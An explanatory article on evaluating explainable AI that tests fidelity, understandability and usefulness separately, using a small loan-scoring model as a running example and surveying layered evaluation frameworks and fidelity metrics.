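# Staged Evaluation of Explainable AI: Testing Fidelity, Understandability and Usefulness Separately

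## What an explainable system is and why explainability is not measured directly

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced its output. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) defines an explainable system as one that describes the reasoning behind its decisions and predictions. The idea is older than current machine learning. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to list, because it stores what it learns from past data as a very large set of numbers, and people can't find the reason for an output by reading them.

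Much software needs no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) note that people do without explanations where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where long experience has taught them to trust the system, and they give postal code sorting as an example. They trace the demand for explanations to "incompleteness", meaning that people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A bank may want to lend fairly, for example, but have no complete list of the ways a model could be unfair. If staff can see the model's reasons, they can at least check those reasons for unfairness.

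### Readable models and post-hoc explainers

Take a bank that decides on loans with a very small model. The model has three yes/no inputs, which count as 1 for yes and 0 for no: a payslip shows income, bank deposits show the same income, and the applicant's credit history is clean. It computes

score = 0.1 + 0.5 × max(payslip, deposits) + 0.3 × history

and approves at 0.5 or above. The "max" picks the larger of the two values, so one proof of income counts for as much as two.

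| Proof of income (payslip, deposits or both) | Clean credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0.4 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0.6 | approve |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | approve |

Credit history moves an applicant's score by 0.3 but never changes the decision, because applicants without proof of income score at most 0.4 and those with it score at least 0.6.

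A model like this is readable by design because the formula is both the model and its full explanation. Short decision trees and point-scoring sheets are also readable by design. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such models should be used for high-stakes decisions, and that they often lose little or no accuracy when the data come as columns with a clear meaning. One of its main cases is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. However, people cannot always follow a model that is supposed to be readable. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 participants worked through kinds of models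 that researchers usually consider readable, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

When a model is too complicated to read, or its owner keeps it secret, the alternative is a post-hoc explainer, a separate method for explaining a trained model's outputs. A common type is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. For the loan model, the rule "approve everyone with proof of income" would be a surrogate. It reproduces every decision but leaves out credit history, which still affects the score.

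Rudin distrusts surrogates because one that matched the original completely would make the original unnecessary, so any surrogate that people actually need must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate can also match the original's predictions for the wrong reason. Most models that predict reoffending rely on age and criminal history, and in the data that Rudin knows both correlate with race. A surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race, and a defendant would then be told that race decided the score, even though the model never used race as an input. The argument about imperfect matching is weaker against explanations of a single decision, since a statement about one applicant can be exactly true without reproducing the whole model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that for many modern models, including large language models, nobody knows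 how to build a readable equivalent, and post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### What explanations look like

A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the model as a whole. The kind people need depends on their role. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) use a bank as an example. An executive wants a global explanation, for assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors. A loan officer checking one recommendation wants to see similar applicants who got the same result. An applicant who was refused wants to know which few factors to change before applying again.

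Explanations differ in form as well as in audience. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose an applicant has a payslip and a clean history but no matching deposits, and scores 0.9. Compared with an applicant who has none of the three, the payslip contributes 0.5, the history 0.3 and the deposits nothing. If the first applicant also had matching deposits, the score would still be 0.9, but either the payslip or the deposits could account for the same 0.5. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, would give each of them 0.25 in this comparison. A method that removes one input at a time would give both of them zero, because the score stays at 0.9 when only one of them is missing.

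A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. People tend to read more into such a statement than it contains. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that she needs $14,000. She plans to save for two years, but the counterfactual does not guarantee that the model would approve a 34-year-old with that balance, or even a 32-year-old with a larger one. If the model is irregular enough, her plan can fail even though the counterfactual is formally correct.

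An explanation by example shows the applicant's nearest neighbours in the data, such as four people with a clean history and no proof of income who were all refused. The reader has to work out which shared traits mattered. A text explanation states the reason in a sentence, such as "we could not confirm your income". A sentence written by a language model can sound reasonable but have no connection to the computation that produced the decision.

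Researchers have recently moved on to other forms of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal workings in terms of human concepts, and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Feature attribution came third at 18%. But when the same team asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution.

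### Why one verdict hides different failures

A self-employed woman applies for a loan. She has no payslips, has not sent in records of any bank deposits and has a blemished credit history. The loan model scores her at 0.1, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank could explain the refusal in several ways.

The explanation could give her credit history as the reason for the refusal. That would be short and clear, and it would have high plausibility, meaning that it matches what a person would expect or accept. But it would be false, because with a clean history she would have scored 0.4 and the bank would still have refused her. She might spend a year repairing her record for nothing. The explanation lacks fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output.

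The bank could instead print the formula in its letter. Every detail would be true, but many applicants would be unable to work out what they should do. This is a failure of understandability, the extent to which intended users can grasp and predict what the model does. Even exact descriptions can fail in this way. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested specifications written in a formal logic that many engineers had assumed to be readable. They asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether a given set of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they did better on valid ones than on faulty ones.

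The bank could instead write that it would have approved her if she had provided a payslip showing her income. This is true, since her score would have been 0.6, and anybody can understand it. But she has no employer to issue a payslip, and the bank does not tell her that deposits would also have worked. The explanation fails on usefulness, which is how much it improves what users achieve in their real task. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same criticism of counterfactuals that would require an applicant to change age or race.

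In experiments on apartment prices, making a model easier to understand did not make it more useful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that showed people the same predictions from a pricing model and varied only how the model was presented. Participants who saw a version with two features and visible weights were best at predicting the model's outputs, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. In the first experiment, participants who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments. A text warning about those apartments essentially eliminated that difference, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people.

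Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a latent property, which means nobody can set or measure it directly. A designer can change the number of features or reveal the weights, and an evaluator can record how well people predict the model's output or catch its mistakes. The same change may improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, likewise reject the idea that explainability is a yes/no property and divide it into twelve properties. The American standards agency NIST (2021) lists being "understandable to individual users" and correctly reflecting the system's process as separate principles. Mohseni and colleagues go further and divide the system itself into layers, each with its own test.

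Asking users for an overall opinion does not solve this problem. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used an assistant that teaches chess concepts to show that most explanations raise user satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. The false letter about credit history could therefore score well in such a survey.

### Three kinds of evaluation

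Nobody can measure explainability directly, so evaluators choose observable quantities to represent parts of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify these evaluation methods by who takes part and what they are asked to do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call evaluation by computation alone, without human participants, "functionally-grounded". A researcher might count the rules in an explanation, or change the inputs it marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. These tests cost little, and a computer can repeat them for thousands of explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the measure. They also accept it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Without earlier validation with people, it is hard to know what a good score means. A model that uses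 few features and a model that relies on few stored examples are both "sparse", but counting the features or examples doesn't show which model people would understand better.

In human-grounded evaluation, people work on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants can be laypeople, who are easier to recruit than experts and cost less. In forward simulation, they see an applicant's details and an explanation, then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They can also be asked what would have to change for the model to decide differently, or which of two explanations is better. Their choice between explanations shows which one they prefer, but little about whether they understand the model.

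Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing their real task. Loan officers, for example, would process applications with and without explanations, and the evaluator would check whether the explanations helped them find more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing the system's explanations with ones written by other people, which is a demanding standard. Such studies take the most time and money, but they directly test what the bank built the system to do.

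Their rule is to choose an evaluation that matches the claim. A researcher who claims to have made explanations shorter can count words, but one who claims to help loan officers needs to test the explanations with loan officers, or at least with people doing similar work.

### How often researchers test with people

Computation-only evaluation dominates the literature, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested testing with people. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found some kind of human study in 128 of the rest.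 Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

The percentage depends heavily on the search terms. A paper counted in the smaller group only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so the filter would have excluded the abstract by Slack and colleagues, which reports a user study with 1,000 participants, and the 2018 abstract by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which reports 3,800. The search also missed studies described only in a paper's main text, and it left out workshop papers, reviews and work in other languages. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that a broad test with people is probably unnecessary. They reply that even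 a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%.

Surveys that examined the contents of papers found more user testing than the 0.7% figure suggests. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five tested with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing. In the 617 newer papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test fidelity. These percentages are approximate because a language model coded the papers, and it agreed with the team's own reading on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers. Neither survey covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, and the true share at the main AI conferences is probably between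 a tenth and a fifth.

Evidence from a human study can still be weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as including a human study, 13 did not report the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the system explainable.

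## Dividing the goal into layers, each with its own test

If participants say a system is not explainable, its builders still don't know what to fix. Mohseni and colleagues reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, data visualization and human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software. Machine-learning researchers mostly computed scores for their algorithms, while researchers in the other two fields more often ran studies with people. The framework developed from the review gives each part of a system its own test and puts the tests in order.

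### Three nested layers

The framework has three nested layers. The outermost layer contains the system's goals: who will use it, what for, and what they need explained. The middle layer is the interface, which determines how an explanation looks and what users can do with it. The innermost layer is the explanation algorithm, which can be a readable model or a complicated model with a post-hoc explainer.

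The design team works from the goal back to the model, then tests in the opposite order. Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to catch wrong refusals. The team starts from that goal and decides that officers need to see how much each input contributed to a score. It then chooses a way to show this, perhaps a bar chart next to the application, and finally a model and an attribution method that can supply the numbers. When testing, the team checks whether the numbers reflect the model, then whether officers can read the chart, and finally whether they catch more wrong refusals.

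Mohseni and colleagues set out the process in seven guidelines, three of which deal with evaluation. They numbered the guidelines from the outermost layer inward, but evaluation starts at the innermost layer, so a team carries out the evaluation guidelines in the order 7, 5, 3.

| Layer | What the team decides | Evaluation guideline | What the team measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System goals (outermost) | purpose, users, what to explain | 3 | trust, reliance, task performance |
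| Interface | format, amount of detail, interaction | 5 | understanding, satisfaction, mental models |
| Explanation algorithm (innermost) | model, post-hoc explainer | 7 | fidelity, trustworthiness of the model |

Under Guideline 7, the team checks the fidelity of any post-hoc explainer. It also checks the model itself, for example whether a model of financial risk is reliable. A model can fail while its explanation passes. For example, an explanation might accurately show that a loan model relies on applicants' postcodes. Engineers often look for such faults by reading explanations, so it makes sense to check fidelity before drawing conclusions about the model. Mohseni and colleagues want this layer tested first because errors in it can mislead the team in all later design decisions and tests.

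Guideline 5 is titled "Evaluate Explanation Usefulness", but it is mostly about understandability. The team measures whether users understand the explanation, whether it satisfies them, and how accurately they picture the way the system works (their mental model). Mohseni and colleagues advise teams to keep these studies narrow, comparing particular charts or wordings and leaving broad outcomes for later.

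Those broad outcomes, including success at the task, come under Guideline 3, in which the team compares the whole system with its original goals. Mohseni and colleagues warn against doing this too early. If engineers are still making basic changes to the algorithm, participants may judge explanations that will not exist in the final version. The choice of participants also matters, since a system designed for novices may not help experts.

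At the start of the project, the team also writes down requirements for each layer. After each round of tests, it compares the results with these requirements and decides whether to stop or redesign. The framework contains no standard requirements, so each team has to set its own.

### Five families of measures

Mohseni and colleagues sort the measures in the literature into five families. One of these, computational measures, belongs to the innermost layer. For example, a researcher can take a model that is readable by design, run a post-hoc explainer on it as if it were unreadable, and compare the explainer's answer with the known one. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their explainer LIME this way. The method works only with models simple enough to read, so it doesn't show how the explainer performs on models too complicated to read.

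Some computational measures don't measure fidelity. For example, comparing explanations with human annotations, such as the words people marked as important in a text, measures plausibility. Das and colleagues, cited by Mohseni and colleagues, report that models that answer questions about images do not seem to attend to the same regions as people, so an accurate explanation of such a model would get a low score.

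Tests of mental models include interviews, questionnaires and forward simulation. Researchers can also ask participants to predict when the AI model will fail. Bansal and colleagues used a game in which participants earned money based on their score, and found that people got worse at predicting failures as the data and the model became more complicated.

Another group of measures covers satisfaction and what Mohseni and colleagues call explanation usefulness. For most of these measures, researchers collect opinions through interviews or rating scales, but they also measure the time and mental effort an explanation takes. Bunt and colleagues found that for everyday recommendations, such as those on Amazon and YouTube, the time and effort of looking at an explanation could outweigh the benefit.

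The remaining two families belong to the outermost layer. To measure trust and reliance, researchers can ask people how much they trust a system or observe how often they follow it. To measure task performance, they can record success rates, completion times or the number of wrong outputs that users catch. Sometimes the outcome is the model's own performance, as when Kulesza and colleagues had people use explanations to correct an email classifier and then measured how well it worked.

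Mohseni and colleagues advise teams to break an outcome like trust into several well-defined measures. A loan officer might believe that a system is usually right but have no idea when it will be wrong. A single trust score would combine these two judgments, so if it rose, the team could not tell which had changed. Separate scales for reliability and predictability would avoid this. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, 2020) found that explanations affected both how users' trust developed over time and its final level. A questionnaire at the end of a study would record only the final level.

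### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers on adaptive systems began proposing layered evaluation in about 2000, long before explainable AI became a large field. An adaptive system changes its behaviour to suit each user, like a teaching program that picks exercises according to what a student seems to know. If the student learns nothing, the program may have misjudged her knowledge, or it may have judged it correctly and picked a bad exercise. A final exam can't distinguish between these, so the researchers proposed evaluating each part of the program separately. By about 2010 they had a common framework that matched evaluation methods to layers and to stages of development.

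Munzner addressed a similar problem in visualization research in her 2009 paper, *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation*, which divided the design of visualization tools into four levels. She was dissatisfied with existing guides because they described how to carry out evaluation methods but rarely explained when to choose one over another. She instead started from what can go wrong at each level, which she called "threats to validity".

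| Level | What can go wrong | Checks before the tool works | Checks once the tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem (outermost) | the users do not have this problem | interview and observe users | see how many users adopt the tool |
| Abstraction | the tool shows the wrong thing | none listed | users try it on their own work |
| Visual design and interaction | the way of showing it does not work | justify the design by known principles of perception | laboratory study of speed and errors |
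| Algorithm (innermost) | the code is too slow | analyse its complexity | measure time and memory |

Testing one level does not validate another. Timing an algorithm does not show whether a new kind of chart is readable, and a laboratory study of a task chosen by the researchers does not show whether anyone outside the laboratory needs to do that task. Munzner considered this mismatch a common problem in weak visualization papers.

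Munzner thought the abstraction level was often the hardest to get right. Many early web tools drew maps of the links between pages to help people who felt lost while browsing. But people don't need to know the link structure to find a page, so the maps only gave them more to think about, however well the designers drew them. Munzner cites one of her own papers, from 1995, as an example.

Explanations can fail in the same way. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again may receive a chart of how much each input contributed to her score. Even if the numbers are accurate and the chart is easy to read, it is the wrong kind of explanation for her. Mohseni and colleagues place "what to explain" in the outermost layer of their framework, and the formal test of that layer comes last. They therefore recommend preliminary interviews and experiments with users while the team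 is still choosing the type of explanation.

### The fake-news assistant

Mohseni and colleagues tried the framework on their own project, an assistant for a website where people read and share news. Eight university researchers with backgrounds in human-computer interaction, visualization and AI had worked on it for a year. The assistant predicted whether a story was fake and explained the prediction to readers with no special knowledge of AI or news analysis. The team expected that explanations would lead readers to trust and rely on the assistant. It also hoped that readers would learn the model's strengths and weaknesses well enough to give the developers useful feedback.

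To decide what to explain, the team read earlier research on detecting false information and on news feeds. The team kept technical detail to a minimum because the readers were not experts. The interface designers then met the machine-learning designers to find out which explanations the available models could supply. The interface designers drew several sketches, made mock-ups of the best three and tried them on a few people. After watching and interviewing the participants, they kept the design that was easiest to understand.

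The algorithm's raw explanations needed a lot of tidying. The team removed features that looked like noise and put the attribution scores on a common scale. Because the assistant combined several models, the team also had to reconcile explanations that contradicted one another. To simplify the display, the team filtered out features with very low scores. Mohseni and colleagues present this filter as a trade-off between clarity and fidelity.

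For the innermost test, the team read the model's explanations after each round of design. This led them to search the training data for mislabelled examples and irrelevant articles, and removing these improved the model's performance. However, the published account of this test describes only a qualitative review and gives no fidelity score. Such a review is good at finding explanations that look strange, but it can miss sensible-looking explanations that are wrong about the model.

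At the interface layer, the team ran a series of small studies in which each participant tried several designs in one session. Readers saw low-scoring keywords as clutter, so the team stopped showing keywords below a cut-off score. It also used comments from reviewers inside and outside the project to improve the method for later studies.

The outermost test consisted of several large studies with novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants collected news stories and flagged the fake ones with the assistant's help. The team measured how much participants trusted the assistant, how often they agreed with it, and whether the stories they shared were true. It also measured how well they could guess the assistant's output. This measure of understandability, called forward simulation, would normally belong to the interface layer.

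After one round, the team analysed the participants' mental models and found a fault in the innermost layer. The training data was imbalanced between fake and true news, so the model was usually more confident when it predicted that a story was fake. Neither the review of explanations nor the interface studies had revealed this.

The case shows that a team can follow the framework through a real project, but it is weak evidence that the framework leads to better systems. The same team had designed the framework, and no second team built the same assistant in a different way for comparison. In his dissertation, Mohseni adds two examples, a system that recognizes activities in videos and a tool for naming the visual concepts inside a neural network. He applied the framework to both only after other people had designed them, so neither is a trial of it. Mohseni and colleagues accept that the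 framework's value still has to be shown in further cases, and that it gives little detail on each step.

### Testing the argument for separate tests

The argument for dividing the evaluation has three premises: the layers can fail separately, errors in an inner layer spread outward, and a test of the whole system cannot locate the fault. If all three are true, a team needs a separate test for each layer and has good reason to begin with the innermost.

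The layers can fail separately. The bank's letter to a refused applicant could be simple but false, or true but unreadable. People can also confuse fidelity with understandability. Mohseni and colleagues cite an experiment in which Curran and colleagues showed people three kinds of explanation from the same image-recognition model. Participants' trust in the correctness of an explanation depended on how clear it was, so asking them about fidelity would have measured understandability instead.

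The boundary between layers is less clear than the premise suggests, as the filter in the fake-news assistant shows. Suppose one word adds 0.30 to an article's fake-news score and twenty other words add 0.02 each. With a cut-off of 0.05, the reader sees only the first word, even though the twenty hidden words together add more (0.40). The explainer's full output might reflect the model perfectly, so a team that tests fidelity only on the raw scores would miss this problem. It has to test the explanation as users see it, and test it again if the interface changes.

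Hiding such words can also remove a warning that the model is poor. Readers of the fake-news assistant disliked the low-scoring keywords, but if the model really did use odd words to judge the news, those keywords described it accurately.

Errors spread outward in the sense that users who receive false reasons will probably form a false picture of the model, however good the interface is. But later tests may still have good results. Mohseni and colleagues cite Herman's argument that human evaluation may favour persuasive explanations over accurate ones, because people like simple explanations. Some users will also ignore the explanation, so its errors won't affect their work. A fault in an inner layer can therefore raise or lower the results of an outer layer's test, or leave them unchanged. Experiments are needed to find out how far success in one layer predicts success in the next, and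 this uncertainty is a reason to test the inner layer directly.

Errors also spread inward, a direction Munzner emphasizes because each outer decision determines what the inner levels have to do. If a bank chooses the wrong thing to explain, its engineers will build an accurate algorithm for the wrong explanation. A team that followed the order 7, 5, 3 without first speaking to users could spend months on fidelity before learning that applicants needed something else. Starting with the innermost test makes sense only after some check on the goal.

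The third premise, that a whole-system test cannot locate the fault, holds for any single overall result. Suppose loan officers catch no more wrong refusals with explanations than without them. The explanations may be false, hard to read or irrelevant to finding errors, or the officers may already have been catching nearly all the wrong refusals. Any of these would produce the same result. Munzner gives a similar warning about visualization tools, where a slow algorithm can make a good interaction technique look bad.

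But the fake-news team did find an inner fault during a whole-system test, because it had measured readers' mental models along with their trust and performance. A team therefore doesn't always need a separate study for each layer, since one study with several well-chosen measures can provide clues about more than one. Researchers can also look for the source of a problem by varying one layer at a time within a full experiment, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the presentation of their apartment-price model. This requires more participants, because each version of the system needs its own group.

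The team could probably have found the data imbalance without users, by comparing the model's average confidence on fake and true stories. A reviewer who reads explanations one at a time sees which words mattered in each article, but a difference in confidence shows up only across many articles. The innermost test missed the imbalance because it was too narrow, and passing a test rules out only the faults in that layer that the test could detect.

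Neither framework requires a single pass in strict order. Mohseni and colleagues describe repeated cycles, and Munzner writes that designers rarely complete the levels in sequence. In one of her examples, a tool for managing web servers, the designers needed management approval to meet the real users, so many of the interviews took place after they had a working prototype. She thinks separate levels are useful because people can check whether each one is right, regardless of the order of the work. Designers can also test outer decisions early with paper prototypes, or with a person secretly standing in for the software.

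Passing every separate test would not guarantee that the whole system works. Munzner doubts that complex reasoning tasks can be broken down completely into simple components. For example, a loan officer may be able to read every chart correctly in a quiet study but have no time to look at one when forty applications are waiting, a problem that only a test of the real task would reveal.

### Other ways to divide explainability

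NIST's four principles describe what a system should do, without assigning each principle to a part of the system. The system should give reasons, and those reasons should be understandable and correct. The last principle is that it should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has enough confidence in its output. The framework of Mohseni and colleagues has no separate layer for this principle and treats the display of uncertainty as part of interface design. The principle matters for the loan model if all the past applicants were employees and a self-employed person applies. Even if the explanation of her score is accurate and clear, the bank should not be using the score.

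Nauta and colleagues sort their twelve properties of explanations into three groups: content, presentation, and relation to the user. These groups resemble the three layers, but none of them covers success at the user's task, so an explanation could do well on all twelve properties without making a loan officer any better at finding errors.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation, which differ in participants and task, can combine with the layers in unexpected ways. For instance, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who tried to pick the better of two models from explanations alone. Choosing a model is a real task for an engineer, so the experiment addressed an outcome from the outermost layer, but it involved no people. A team that reports such a result needs to state both the layer and the kind of participant, because "we tested whether explanations help users choose a model"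 could describe either a study with engineers or a simulation.

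## Fidelity: whether the explanation matches the model

In the framework of Mohseni and colleagues, testing starts at the innermost layer with fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Many researchers call it faithfulness. It matters whenever somebody uses an explanation as evidence about the model, for instance to find the cause of a wrong prediction. It also matters legally for American lenders, whose credit refusal notices must give reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

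Fidelity is easy to define but hard to score, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers have therefore developed many indirect tests. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that propose computational metrics for evaluating explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure fidelity directly, more than for any other property.

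### A convincing explanation of a bad model

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The ward with the sickest patients uses a portable scanner that prints a small letter in the corner of each image, and the model has learned to rely on that letter. An explainer then produces a heatmap, a copy of the image in which the brightest regions are supposed to be the ones that most affected the model's prediction. If the lungs are bright, doctors will find the heatmap convincing, so it has high plausibility, but it is wrong about the model. A heatmap with a bright corner would look like a malfunction, but it would have high fidelity and would give the hospital a reason not to use the model.

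Dembinsky and colleagues describe the doctors' difficulty in general terms. A heatmap can look sensible when the model and the explainer are both good or both bad, and strange when only one of them is good. People who judge by appearance reach the right conclusion only when the model and the explainer are both good.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse fidelity with plausibility, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but false, she may be worse off than with no explanation. They recommend keeping human judgement out of fidelity tests, because people cannot tell whether an explanation matches a model they don't understand, and wouldn't need the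 explanation if they did understand it. For the same reason, they reject tests that compare an explanation with the words or regions that people have marked as important.

They also reject users' success as evidence of fidelity, using a hypothetical explainer that highlights random ordinary words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions with nicer-looking highlights, and they make better decisions. The explanations are useful, but the highlighted text has nothing to do with the model's output.

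### Accuracy, stability and completeness

An explanation can be true or false regardless of whether the model's prediction is correct. The X-ray model may be right about most of the hospital's patients, but an explanation that points to the letter is correct whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between accuracy and fidelity in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained three kinds of model on 32 datasets and explained individual predictions with three methods. How well a model predicted was only weakly related to how well its explanations scored. On one of the two fidelity metrics, explanations tended to score lower for cases that all three models got wrong, so accuracy and fidelity are not fully independent in practice.

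Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the largest change within a small distance r of the input x:

max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. An explainer that gave every applicant the same reasons would get a perfect score of zero but explain nothing. Pereira and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Their methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear surrogate around one input, and Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from samples. For correct predictions on datasets where the models had an F1-score (a common accuracy measure) of 90 to 95%, LIME's attributions changed by 0.18 on average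 and Kernel SHAP's by 1.36. But LIME scored lower on a fidelity metric that runs from −1 to 1, averaging 0.13 to Kernel SHAP's 0.28.

"Stable" can also mean that an explainer gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, generated ten explanations for each case and found SHAP much more stable than LIME. Pereira and colleagues changed the input between explanations, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

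Similar inputs can get similar outputs from a model for different reasons, so an explanation can be faithful without being stable. Some evaluators assume otherwise and treat stability as a sign of fidelity. The bank's loan model is a counterexample. One applicant has a payslip and a clean credit history, and another has both of these plus matching bank deposits. Both score 0.9, but removing the payslip would lower the first applicant's score by 0.5 and leave the second's unchanged. An explanation of what each payslip contributes should therefore differ sharply between them. Still, much instability is noise from the explainer. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages explanations over nearby inputs, improved both stability and fidelity in most cases.

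Completeness has at least two meanings. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides fidelity into soundness, meaning the explanation is true of the model, and completeness, meaning it contains enough information to compute the output. When the bank told a self-employed applicant that a payslip would have secured her loan, the statement was sound but incomplete because it left out the deposits.

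In feature attribution, completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a chosen reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) include it among the axioms they use to compare methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. An applicant with all three inputs at 1 scores 0.9 and the reference applicant, with none, scores 0.1, so the attributions should add up to 0.8. Completeness is a weak requirement, because a method could satisfy it by attributing the whole 0.8 to credit history, which contributes only 0.3.

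Jacovi and Goldberg add that fidelity is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always find such an input. They would rather know how far an explanation can be trusted for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

When the explanation is itself a model, such as a short list of rules, an evaluator can run both on the same inputs and count how often they agree:

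agreement = number of inputs on which surrogate and model give the same output ÷ number of inputs tested

The surrogate "approve everyone with a payslip" is wrong on two of the loan model's eight possible input combinations, the two in which the applicant has deposits but no payslip. Its agreement with the model is therefore 6/8, or 75%. But an evaluator would normally measure agreement on real applications. If only 20 of the bank's last 1,000 applicants had deposits and no payslip, agreement would be 98%. The surrogate would still be wrong about those 20, who would most need to know about deposits.

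A surrogate can match every one of the model's decisions without using the same factors, as "approve everyone with proof of income" does when it leaves out credit history. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the agreement test assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Rudin shows how this assumption can fail with the example of a surrogate that uses race to imitate a model based on age and criminal history. Velmurugan and colleagues therefore distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on how the model reaches them. High agreement is good evidence that a surrogate will predict the model's outputs on similar inputs, but weak evidence about the model's reasons.

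Most explanations do not produce predictions that can be compared with the model's. An evaluator could ask people to predict the model's output from a heatmap, but a wrong prediction could mean either that the heatmap is false or that it is hard to read. For attributions and highlighted text, researchers usually test fidelity by changing the input instead.

### Removing inputs and watching the output

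If an input really mattered, removing it should change the output. A perturbation metric turns this idea into a score. The best-known pair, deletion and insertion, comes from *RISE* (2018), which introduced a method for explaining image classifiers. For deletion, the evaluator ranks the pixels by their attributions, removes the highest-ranked ones first, and records the model's probability for the original class after each step. For insertion, the evaluator starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each procedure produces a curve, and the area under it is the score. With n steps, where s₀ is the output at the start and s₁ to sₙ are the outputs after each step:

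area = (1/n) × [(s₀ + s₁)/2 + (s₁ + s₂)/2 + … + (sₙ₋₁ + sₙ)/2]

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly under deletion, giving a small area under the curve, and rise quickly under insertion, giving a large one.

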